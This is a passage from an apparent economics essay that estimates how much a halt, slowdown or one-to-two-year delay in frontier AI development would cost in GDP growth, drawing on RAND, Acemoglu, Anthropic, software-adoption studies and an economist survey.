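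Sytsma notes that his 0.2 points of extra growth are close to Acemoglu's estimate of 0.10 to 0.16 points a year, but the two figures measure different things. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) explains that Acemoglu counts savings on "easy" tasks that AI can do for ordinary firms, such as transcribing audio, and thinks these tasks affect only about 5 percent of output. Sytsma counts gains from better research. If both are right, the gains should be added together, giving growth of roughly 2.1 percent and a retained share of about 8 percent.

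Two months after the report came out, Sytsma (2025) described the missing effect himself in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, writing that AI tools can make existing workers better at their jobs. He cited another RAND estimate that AI will add between 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth through 2040. He also compared American productivity growth in 2010–2019 with growth from 2023 to mid-2025. The contribution from extra capital per worker rose from about 0.3 points a year to 0.9, and that from a better-skilled workforce rose from 0.2 to 0.4. Total factor productivity improved only modestly, and he warns that the comparison doesn't show that AI caused the changes.

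If tools used by ordinary workers added one further percentage point a year, Tool World would grow by 3.0 percent a year, and the retained share by mean growth would be (3.0 − 1.8) / (5.8 − 1.8), or 30 percent. The tools would have to raise output per worker by about 22 percent by 2045. That is within the range of gains Sytsma cites, but a gain on some tasks does not mean an equal gain on a whole job. If the same tools also added a point to Agent World's growth, the share would be 24 percent.

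Forecasts for AI as a whole suggest other plausible additions to growth. AI Frontiers reports forecasts of about 0.5 points a year from the OECD and 1.5 from Goldman Sachs. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* lists several others close to Goldman's. Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) includes a forecast of 2.8 points by Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. None of these forecasters assumed that a person would check everything AI does, so their figures may be too high for tools alone.

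| Extra growth from tools used by ordinary workers | Retained share by mean growth | By median growth | By GDP in 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Sytsma's result) | 5% | 7% | 1% |
| 0.5 points | 18% | 25% | 5% |
| 1 point | 30% | 43% | 10% |
| 1.5 points | 43% | 61% | 15% |
| 2.8 points | 75% | 107% | 29% |

The table keeps Agent World as Sytsma reported it. In the bottom row, tools alone produce faster growth than the median Agent World, which shows how much the conclusion depends on the small number he assigned to tools. The last column stays low in every row because the runs with extremely high growth still dominate average GDP.

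Even with an extra percentage point of annual growth, Tool World's economy would be about 1.8 times its 2025 size by 2045. Tegmark's hopes for tool AI would require at least fourfold growth in that time. At its mean growth rate, even Agent World's economy would only triple.

The model's research boost may also be too high for the next few years. In May 2026 AI Frontiers found no upturn in scientific productivity and no obvious change in patents per researcher in the United States, though such data lag behind the research.

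### Whether the agent figure is an upper bound

Sytsma describes Agent World as an upper bound on the economic benefits. He assumes that agents are safe and do what people want, and that displaced workers find other useful work or enjoy the leisure without disruption. He also assumes that there is enough electricity for the hardware, although many runs have millions or billions of agents by 2045. Every agent is at least as productive as an average worker, which he concedes may not be true of existing systems.

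Sytsma has since called perfect substitution between people and AI "a strong claim" that may exaggerate how easily AI can replace people in the near term. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a later report on competition between countries, replaces that assumption with a formula in which the elasticity of substitution can take other values. Each additional agent then adds less to the effective workforce while people still do much of the work, but this effect fades once agents do nearly everything. He studied only cases where agents and people can replace each other fairly easily. If they were strong complements, the number of people would limit growth in Agent World as it does in Tool World, and the gap between the two would narrow.

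The assumption about hardware spending also looks high at present. If the draws cover the range evenly, the average run devotes about 5 percent of GDP to computing hardware every year. According to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on all kinds of capital in 2025, a little over 1 percent of US GDP, and forecasts for 2026 are roughly double that. The paper adds that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. Agents as capable as those in Sytsma's model would presumably earn those profits, but firms have to invest before they know whether the profits will come.

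Other assumptions could make his estimate too low. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, he takes the human brain to perform 10^15 operations a second. He gives each agent the hours of a full-time employee, which comes to about 2 × 10^19 operations a day. One unit of hardware in the model performs 8.6 × 10^19 operations a day, so it should run about four such agents, but the top of his range is a hundredth of an agent. Even his most efficient agents therefore use about 400 times as much hardware as his figure for the brain implies. They are closer to the reasoning models of 2025. Aguirre's estimate that o3 needs 10^20 operations a second to match one person falls within the range. If developers get near the efficiency of the brain, Agent World could grow much faster than the report shows, because the number of agents per unit of hardware matters more than anything else in the model.

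The research equation is also generous, at least as Sytsma prints it. Doubling the number of researchers would eventually raise total factor productivity to about 2.3 times its level, while the estimate that Erdil and Besiroglu used implies a gain of only a quarter. The full effect takes far longer than twenty years, but the equation makes large numbers of AI researchers look more valuable in both the short and long run. So "upper bound" is a fair description of how smoothly society adopts agents in the model, but a poor one of how efficient the agents might become.

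### What would offset the gap, and what a year is worth

Sytsma also calculated how much the benefits missing from his model, such as safety, would have to be worth for Tool World to match Agent World. He added up each run's output to 2045, discounted future years at 8 percent, and compared the two worlds for planners with different attitudes to risk. The missing benefits would have to be worth 1.2 times 2025 GDP for a very cautious planner and 2.8 times for one nearly indifferent to risk. Caution lowers the figure because much of Agent World's average advantage comes from a few runs with very high output, which a cautious planner gives less weight.

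These amounts are small beside an economy 3.6 times as large, mostly because discounting gives the greatest weight to the early years, when the two economies are about the same size. When Sytsma assumed that the growth gap would last beyond 2045, the required benefits rose to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

He valued speed in a similar way, by estimating the value of bringing the takeoff year forward by one year. At an 8 percent discount rate, the median is 0.6 of a year's GDP, and the middle 90 percent of runs range from 0.2 to 3.8. The median is 0.7 at a 5 percent discount rate and 0.4 at 12 percent. He estimates that each month's advance is worth about 5 percent of GDP, or $1.4 trillion for the United States.

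The calculation overstates what an earlier takeoff alone would be worth. From the year before takeoff onwards, Sytsma replaces each year's output with the next year's, which also brings forward growth the economy would have had anyway. The same method would show a gain of about 0.2 of a year's GDP for an economy with no AI that grew by 1.8 percent a year. Agents therefore account for nearer 0.4 of a year's GDP in the median run, and close to nothing in the weakest.

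## Halting new frontier models and spreading the existing ones

Sytsma's restricted economy has no agents, whereas a halt on frontier training would leave agents legal but cap the quality of the models that run them. If every developer stopped permanently at the end of 2026, nobody would release a general model better than OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Once the open-weight followers had caught up, growth from AI would have to come from spreading a fixed set of models and learning to use them better. Estimates of what existing models could add to yearly productivity growth range from 0.05 to 1.8 percentage points.

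### How much AI firms already use

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI in any business function. In early November 2025, 17.3 percent had. In the survey that ended on October 4, 2026, 24.6 percent had, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Most businesses are small, so these shares understate how many people work somewhere that uses AI. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), puts the share at 18 percent of firms in the winter of 2025–26, but 32 percent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates from the Bureau's data that by October 2026 the share had reached 40.7 percent among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8 percent among those with 20 to 49.

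Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026), and more people said yes to the broader question that followed. Businesses' plans have predicted later use fairly well, though. At the start of 2025 about 9 percent planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that many did. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23 percent expected to be using it within six months. The autumn figure was slightly above that.

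Surveys of individuals or executives find more use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41 percent of individuals used generative AI for work by November 2025. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69 percent of firms used AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. But executives who used it did so for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Goldman Sachs surveyed graduates of its training programme for small businesses, a keen group, and found that 86 percent used AI in 2026, but only 18 percent of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026).

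Relatively few organisations have redesigned their work around AI, according to The National, and agents were still rare in the Stanford survey. The best measure of how deeply AI has been adopted is the share of working hours in which people use it. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, cited in The National, found that generative AI accounted for 5.7 percent of US working hours in August 2025. If people got 30 percent more done in those hours, output would be about 1.7 percent higher than without AI. If people eventually got the same gain in half of all working hours, output would be 15 percent higher, which over ten years would add about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth. The 30 percent is a guess, and later gains may be smaller because people probably started with the work where AI helped most.

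The pace of adoption is also hard to project, because a firm counts as an AI user even if only one employee asks a chatbot to edit an email. The share of businesses using AI rose by 7.3 points in a little under eleven months, and at that rate every business would use it in about nine years.

### Why inventions pay off late

The National's columnist compares AI with electricity, which factories had long before they got much out of it. An owner who replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor, but kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building, saved little. Larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor and laid out the floor to suit the work. The economist Robert Solow complained in 1987 that he could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study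 of one software company, sums up later research, which found that the big computer investments of the 1970s to 1990s raised productivity only when combined with new workflows, new skills and decisions made further down the organisation.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone* that AI affects the economy only as people adopt it, and that the pace of adoption depends on people and institutions, however fast the models improve. Adoption requires building useful products, training staff, reorganising firms, and settling laws and norms. They expect this to take decades, as it did with electricity, computing and the internet. They are also sceptical about 10 percent growth, since they think the slowest sector would hold back the rest, and they point out that growth in the Industrial Revolution averaged less than 3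 percent a year. They advise policymakers to concentrate on spreading AI productively and safely, including the AI that already exists.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, a halt would reduce growth only slightly for a long time, because an unrestricted economy couldn't absorb better models much sooner than a restricted one absorbs the existing ones. The share of growth gains retained would be high mainly because better models would have added so little in that time.

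Their argument is about speed, however, and they accept that technical advances are necessary, though not sufficient, for the gains. A fixed set of models can do only a fixed range of things well, and the gains stop once firms have adopted them for those things. One of their own examples shows how hard it can be to tell slow adoption from weak models. They noted in 2025 that nobody had released a useful AI agent for booking travel, and explained that general agents cope only where mistakes have minor consequences, a limitation that travel companies could not fix by reorganising.

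The comparison with electricity may also understate how quickly AI can spread. An AI agent can write the software that connects it to a firm's database, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI wrote almost none of the code changes in early 2025 and about 90 percent of them by April 2026. That company builds software, pays for unlimited AI tools and had a chief technology officer pushing everyone to use them, so its adoption was about as fast as one could expect anywhere.

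### Two estimates of what existing models could add

The lowest well-known estimate belongs to Daron Acemoglu, whose doubts about AI and growth came up in the discussion of tools. In his formula,

gain in total factor productivity = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks

The reasoning is simple accounting. If something makes up 5 percent of all costs and becomes 10 percent cheaper, the economy saves 0.5 percent.

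For the first term, Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, starts from a finding that AI could help with about 20 percent of tasks, then uses another that firms would find it profitable to automate only 23 percent of those within ten years. Multiplying them gives 4.6 percent. For the second term he averages experiments with early chatbots and gets a 27 percent saving in labour cost. Labour is a little over half the cost of these tasks, so the saving in total cost is about 14.4 percent. Then

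0.046 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

or 0.66 percent over a whole decade. He lowers this to about half a percent, because AI will help less with harder tasks than with the easy ones in the experiments. That comes to 0.05 percent a year. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives his estimate for GDP as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years, which is larger because firms add capital as they become more productive.

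*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but leaves out the most important channels. That is a fair objection to using the paper as a forecast of AI's economic effect. It matters less for a halt, because much of what the paper leaves out is faster AI research and new kinds of AI, and a halt would give up much of both anyway.

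Acemoglu's inputs are out of date, though. The 20 percent comes from 2023, when GPT-4 was new, and the 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, which has different costs from language models. If firms found it worthwhile to use AI on every exposed task, the formula would give 0.20 × 0.144, or 2.9 percent over ten years, which is more than four times his result but still under 0.3 percent a year. Reaching a full percentage point a year would take about 40 percent of tasks and a 25 percent saving in total cost. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) applies the same two-part formula to newer evidence, counting a job as exposed if AI could do at least half its activities. Its result falls between Acemoglu's and the much higher estimate that Anthropic published in November 2025.

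Anthropic had Claude review 100,000 of its anonymised conversations and estimate how long each task would take a professional alone and how long it had taken with AI. By these estimates, the tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and AI cut that time by about 80 percent. In one extreme case, a curriculum that would have taken four and a half hours took 11 minutes, while people checking diagnostic images saved only 20 percent, probably because experts already do it quickly. Anthropic weighted each task by how much time workers spend on it and by each occupation's share of US wages, and assumed no gain for tasks that never appeared in the conversations. Assuming also that the whole economy would adopt AI within ten years and that the models would not improve, it estimated that labour productivity would grow an extra 1.8 percent a year, and total factor productivity about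 1.1 percent.

Those assumptions make it close to an estimate of growth under a halt, though Anthropic presented it as an exercise and warned that it was not a prediction.

| | Acemoglu | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence on savings | Experiments with early chatbots | Claude's reading of real conversations |
| Labour saved on an affected task | 27% | About 80% |
| Share of the economy affected | 4.6% of output | About 11% of wages (implied) |
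| Who adopts within ten years | Firms that would profit | Everyone |
| Time spent checking the AI's work | Mostly counted | Left out after the conversation ends |
| Gain in total factor productivity over ten years | 0.5–0.7% | About 11% |

The 11 percent of wages follows from Anthropic's arithmetic. Saving 80 percent of the time lets one person do five times as much, which enters the formula as the natural logarithm of five, 1.61. Ten years at 1.8 percent is 18 percent, and 18 divided by 1.61 is about 11. Anthropic's estimate therefore assumes that AI affects a little more than twice as much of the economy as Acemoglu's does. The rest of the sixteenfold gap between the two estimates, a factor of nearly seven, comes from the difference in savings per task.

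Experiments are the better evidence here, because timing a writer from the first instruction to the finished text includes the minutes spent reading and fixing the draft. Anthropic's estimates leave out work done after the conversation ends, and the company acknowledges that this probably overstates the savings. Randomised trials have found savings of 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and in one case a loss. Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates against 1,000 software tasks with recorded durations. The estimates tracked the real times almost as well as the developers' own forecasts had (a correlation of 0.44, against 0.50), but they were too high for short tasks and too low for long ones.

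Anthropic later cut the estimate roughly in half after counting how often Claude succeeds, The Decoder reported. Weak links lower it further. The formula implies that people keep spending the same share of their time on the tasks AI speeds up, and so produce five times as many memos and spreadsheets, which may be more than firms want. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, as in the ten-task economy, the original inputs give about 1.3 percent a year instead of 1.8, or about 0.7 when Claude's failures are included.

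Newer models would raise the estimate. Anthropic sampled conversations from 2025, and a halt at the end of 2026 would leave much better models in use. If those could help with twice as much work, the same corrected calculation would give about 1.5 percent a year. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent over the next three years, or a little under half a percent a year, and presumably they weren't thinking of a halt. Added growth of 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade seems reasonable. That would make the economy 5 to 16 percent larger than without AI, after which growth would fall back.

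### Where the gains stall in software

Programmers adopted AI earlier than almost anyone, so software offers the best evidence of what happens to time savings after the first task. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where programmers share and manage code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because apparent non-users from the same period might have been using AI privately.

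A programmer writes lines of code, saves them in bundles called commits, and proposes a finished change in a pull request, which colleagues review. A release is a version of the software packaged for users. The table shows how much output at each of these stages had grown 21 to 30 weeks after developers adopted the tool.

| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
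|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests the next bit of code | +228% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Agents working alongside the programmer | +741% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |

Agents that work on their own add more commits. With all three kinds of tool together, commits rise by 180 percent, projects by 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues fitted a production formula to the autocomplete results and found an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25 between the AI's output and human effort at the next stage, lower than the 0.3 Jones and Tonetti prefer for tasks across the economy. Demirer and colleagues call their formula highly stylised, and it describes steps within one industry, so it doesn't establish the economy-wide elasticity.

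Demirer and colleagues also looked at four big app stores. Developers have published many more new apps since mid-2025, but people used the new apps no more in their first three months than they had used earlier ones. Either the extra apps aren't very good or users take time to find them, and the data can't distinguish between the two. The study also leaves out software that companies build for their own use, which may be where much of the value lies. Another limitation is that it relies on developers who chose to adopt AI tools, and they may simply have been more eager. To test this, the researchers ran the same comparison on two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect and the other raised commits by 23 percent, so eagerness alone might account for some of the gain, but far from all of it.

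He and colleagues show the same squeeze inside a single company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44 a month, 2.09 times the early-2025 figure of 21. Part of that rise was a general trend at the company. When He and colleagues compared each developer only with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that AI multiplied pull requests by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave smaller effects that were barely or not at all distinguishable from zero.

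Each reviewer faced about twice as many pull requests, and the share that any person looked at fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share covered by AI reviewers rose from 19 to 84 percent. Developers undid faulty changes no more often than before, but He and colleagues point out that this measure would miss slow damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. They could not measure whether the extra code was worth much to customers.

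The effect of a halt on these gains depends largely on why they kept growing after people adopted the tools. The growth would continue with frozen models if it came from developers learning, but would stop if it came from the models improving.

He and colleagues found that developers gained about 12 percent as soon as they started using AI, and that most of the eventual gain came later as their use accumulated. The later gain looks like learning, but it may also arise because productive developers use AI more. The company's usage also rose so steadily that the study couldn't separate the effects of new models. A made-up model release in August 2025 appeared to help as much as the real ones.

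Demirer and colleagues ran a cleaner test by studying only people who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in its first three weeks, so everyone had the same amount of experience on any given date. The gain fell and then levelled off through two versions of the underlying model, and jumped when Opus 4.5 came out. Early users of autocomplete in 2022, whose tool got no significant model update during the study, showed no such growth. Demirer and colleagues attribute the growth to better models rather than learning. Thirty weeks with an autocomplete tool is a poor guide to what people could learn in ten years with an agent, because agents take more skill to use and companies can reorganise around them. Even so, this evidence suggests that a good part of the progress of 2025 and 2026 would not have happened if developers had stopped training at the start of 2025.

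### What improves when the models do not

The price of running a frozen model would keep falling. At He and colleagues' company, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7 times. If the price of computing keeps halving every two and a half years, the work that cost $856 would cost $214 after five years. If engineers also made the software that runs the models 2.5 times as efficient each year, the rate Aguirre cites for image recognition, the same work would cost about $2. That software rate may be far too high for running language models, and a halt that also restricted chips would slow the fall in computing prices. The asset manager Invesco also expects distillation to continue, which would make today's best capabilities cheaper even if the frontier slowed.

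Because $856 a month is already small next to an engineer's salary, lower prices would matter less for programming than for work that is worth little per hour or jobs that need hundreds of agents at once, such as Anthropic's search for enzymes.

Cheap models can also make up for some unreliability because they can be run several times. According to The Decoder, Claude completed about 60 percent of tasks that would take a person under an hour, and about 45 percent of those that would take over five hours, when software called it directly. Three independent attempts at a job with a 45 percent success rate would produce at least one good result 83 percent of the time. A person or a test must then pick out the good one, which is often possible in programming but much harder for a market forecast or a legal strategy. Repeating the job also doesn't help if the model fails for the same reason each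 time.

People can also help a weak model complete longer tasks. When software calls Claude, its success rate falls to 50% on tasks of about three and a half hours. In ordinary conversations, where users can correct it as they go, Anthropic estimates that this point comes at around 19 hours. The comparison is rough because the two groups bring different tasks, but it suggests that firms could use existing models for long tasks by keeping a person involved. The person's time would then limit output, as it does in Tool World.

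A halt would also let firms keep doing nearly all the work of fitting existing models to their own needs, by connecting them to company records or by fine-tuning them (training them a little further on examples from one field). Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the effort of making AI useful has to happen this way, one field at a time.

Robots are harder to classify. Anthropic counts no gain for tasks that never appeared in its conversations, which would include most physical work. Robotics companies might go on training models to control machines under a halt that covered only general frontier models. But Barnett and his reader discussed robots without agreeing on how far engineers could get with a general model that had stopped improving. If they could not get far, physical work would remain a weak link however cheap office work became.

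Another objection to the idea of a backlog is that better models are what clear it. In early 2025 a randomised study by the research organisation METR found that experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI on code they knew well. The National's columnist blames organisation. But each generation of tools has required less of its users, and at He and colleagues' company the share of pull requests written by AI rose most steeply after Opus 4.5 came out. A firm that has failed to fit an unreliable agent into its accounts department might succeed within a week if the agent stopped making mistakes. Even Invesco, which is relaxed about a slowdown, says that better models and wider adoption reinforce each other.

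A halt might speed up adoption by removing one reason to wait, since a manager who expects a much better model next spring may put off an expensive redesign. Nobody seems to have measured how many firms are waiting.

Results from the company's older code suggest that the backlog can be hard to clear. Developers gained about 44 percent from AI in projects started since 2022. In older projects, part of a codebase that dates back to 2012, they gained about 12 percent, too little to distinguish from zero. Most large firms have a lot of old code. Engineers could spend years of a halt rewriting it so that today's models can handle it, and that would be real diffusion of existing AI. But a better model might read the old code as it stands, which would make the rewriting unnecessary.

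## What slower progress or a delay of a year or two would cost

If a halt were temporary, a firm with old code could wait, because the better model would still arrive later. Most calls in 2026 are for a temporary slowdown, and Amodei speaks of gaining "an extra year or two". The cost of such a delay depends mainly on how fast AI would otherwise have raised growth in those years, and economists and AI companies disagree widely about that.

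### What economists expect from slower progress

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026, also issued by the National Bureau of Economic Research) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts who work in companies or think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average, and the economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour. Fewer than 3 percent of the economists and AI experts invited were in the final sample. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers.

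Everyone forecast US growth under three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all programming jobs that take a person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can. In the rapid scenario, it is better than people at most cognitive and physical work, and robots can help in any home or factory. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a person, whether or not firms use it. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

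The table shows each group's median forecast of yearly GDP growth.

| | Slow, 2025–29 | Moderate, 2025–29 | Rapid, 2025–29 | Slow, 2045–49 | Moderate, 2045–49 | Rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% |

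The differences between columns are the closest thing to an expert estimate of what slower AI progress would cost. By the economists' medians, the economy after five years would be about 3 percent smaller on the slow path than on the moderate path, and about 6 percent smaller than on the rapid path.

The gap widens over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, puts US GDP in 2050 at $54.7 trillion if growth is 3.5 percent and $43.7 trillion if it is 2.5 percent, the rate the economists forecast after weighing all the scenarios. At the slow scenario's 2.0 percent, it would be about $39 trillion.

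The forecasts for the 2040s are a poor guide to the cost of a short delay. The scenarios specify AI's abilities only for 2030. If developers deliberately waited two years, AI could reach the rapid scenario's abilities in 2032, and growth by the late 2040s should be about the same as without the delay. Yet the economists expect growth in the late 2040s of 2.0 percent after slow progress and 3.5 percent after rapid progress, presumably because they took slow progress by 2030 as a sign that AI is hard to improve. The forecasts for 2025–29 don't have this problem, but some economists lowered theirs for the rapid scenario because it might bring war, unrest or worse. The gap between scenarios therefore understates what AI would add to output if it went well.

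The medians also hide a lot of uncertainty. In the rapid scenario, the median economist gave an 80 percent chance that growth in the late 2040s would be between 1 and 7 percent. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the finding that only 5.2 percent of the variance in forecasts lies between the scenarios, so learning which scenario would come true would remove only about a twentieth of the forecasters' uncertainty and disagreement. By comparison, the figure is 89 percent in an invented example in the paper's appendix, where two forecasters expect growth of 6 and 8 percent under rapid progress and little more than 2 percent otherwise. The real figure is low partly because the economists think the rapid scenario is unlikely, and partly because they disagree about how much highly capable AI would do for the economy. They mention that earlier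 inventions took decades to affect productivity, and that power plants and chips are in short supply.

Karger and colleagues also asked about a policy to speed AI up, a "Manhattan Project" that would spend about $120 billion a year of federal money on research and infrastructure, funded by a small sales tax. Economists expected it to add 0.2 percentage points to growth by 2030, the same as they expected from a programme to retrain workers. If a policy that slowed AI by a similar amount had the opposite effect, GDP would be about 1 percent lower after five years.

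### Capability and adoption in Anthropic's scenarios

Much larger losses are possible in the scenarios that Anthropic published in September 2026. Five economists wrote them, including Charles Jones, who expects weak links to hold growth back for a long time. The economists attach no probabilities to the scenarios, which run only to the start of 2030 and leave out advances in robotics.

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
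|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people actually do with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks that AI affects in practice | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

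The first row is about capability and the second about adoption. All three scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026, when AI could affect 14 percent of tasks and people used it for about a tenth of that work. The formula resembles Acemoglu's, with separate terms for capability and adoption:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks AI can affect × adoption × gain per task

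The gain per task enters the calculation as a logarithm, which is 0.80 in the extreme scenario. Multiplying 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 gives 14.4 percent, close to the full model's 13.4 percent. GDP rises by more than twice as much because the economy also builds 56 percent more capital than it would without AI.

Capability and adoption multiply, so each adds little to GDP without the other. Scaling Anthropic's results for the extreme scenario suggests that if models stayed as they were in mid-2026 but adoption still rose to 60 percent, GDP in 2030 would be about 6 percent above the no-AI path instead of 32 percent. The gain would also be about 6 percent if models improved as the scenario assumes but adoption stayed at 10 percent.

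The first calculation may underestimate what existing models can do. The 14 percent counts only the tasks for which people used Claude in late 2025, not everything Claude could have done. Anthropic took its range of 20 to 50 percent for 2030 from ratings of what GPT-4 could speed up with the right software around it. If those ratings are right and existing models can already speed up half of all tasks, 60 percent adoption would leave GDP nearly 20 percent above the no-AI path even if models stopped improving. But adoption might not get near 60 percent without better models.

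The survey's rapid scenario assumes more capable AI than Anthropic's extreme one, yet the economists' median forecast for it is growth of 3.3 percent a year, compared with an average of about 7 percent a year from 2024 to 2030 in Anthropic's scenario. The economists appear to expect firms to be slow to use even very capable AI, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do. On that view, a slowdown would reduce growth only slightly for the first several years.

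The two also differ on who would bear the cost. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, workers' total income in 2030 is only 0.5 percent higher than without AI, while income from capital is 81 percent higher. Unemployment reaches 11.9 percent, compared with 4.6 percent in the substantial scenario, because office workers lose jobs faster than they can move into other kinds of work. A delay in the extreme scenario would therefore postpone gains that go almost entirely to owners of capital, and it would give workers more time to change occupation.

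### The arithmetic of a delay

A delay in its simplest form shifts the whole fast path to later. Suppose AI is about to raise growth to a steady rate g. Everyone agrees to wait two years, the economy grows by 2 percent a year in the meantime, and then growth at rate g begins. From then on,

GDP with the delay / GDP without it = (1.02 / (1 + g))²

If fast growth is 5.8 percent a year, the average for Agent World in RAND's model, a delay leaves GDP about 7 percent lower than it would have been without one. If fast growth is 20 percent a year, GDP is about 28 percent lower. The percentage gap stops widening once fast growth begins, but the output lost each year keeps rising as the economy grows.

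Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* gives a middle case from the *GATE* simulation, in which the world economy grows at 12 percent when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. The table adds this case, the economists' rapid forecast, and explosive growth of 30 percent.

| Growth without a delay | GDP lost, one-year delay | GDP lost, two-year delay | GDP lost, two-year delay with 3% growth meanwhile |
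|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 0.6% |
| 5.8% | 3.6% | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| 12% | 8.9% | 17.1% | 15.4% |
| 20% | 15.0% | 27.8% | 26.3% |
| 30% | 21.5% | 38.4% | 37.2% |

The last column assumes that firms make better use of existing models during the delay, adding one percentage point of growth a year. This is the middle of the 0.5 to 1.5 point range that seems plausible for a halt. The extra growth recovers three quarters of the loss if fast growth would have been 3.3 percent, about a quarter if 5.8 percent, and almost nothing if 30 percent.

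Growth after the delay could also be faster than it would have been. Researchers could spend the two years on better algorithms, chip makers could keep building, and firms could reorganise their work, so the next models would spread quickly when they arrived. If the economy then grew by 7 percent a year instead of 5.8, it would close the 7 percent gap in about six and a half years, or in less than five with the extra growth from existing models. Closing the 28 percent gap would be much harder, taking eight years even if the economy grew by 25 percent a year instead of 20.

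These recoveries depend on what the slowdown restricts. If it also limited chip production or drove investors away, the economy might end the delay with less computing power than it would otherwise have had, and the gap could widen afterward.

A steady rate also obscures the timing of the losses, which hardly anyone would notice through most of 2027. In Anthropic's scenarios, almost all of the difference comes after 2027, as capability, adoption and the gain per task rise together. By the paper's formulas, AI in the extreme scenario would have raised GDP by only about 7 percent at the start of 2028, compared with 32 percent two years later. Delaying the whole path by two years, including adoption, would therefore leave GDP at the start of 2030 about 19 percent lower than without the delay.

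Sytsma's median value for a one-year shift in RAND's model is 0.6 of a year's GDP. This arithmetic gives about the same figure for a one-year delay at 5.8 percent growth, if one adds up twenty years of losses and discounts them at 8 percent. Companies have adopted far shorter delays, such as the six weeks Anthropic waited before pretraining its next model. If the whole frontier, and with it the whole growth path, slipped by six weeks, GDP would be about 0.4 percent lower at 5.8 percent growth and 1.9 percent lower at 20 percent.

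### One investor's estimate of the market reaction

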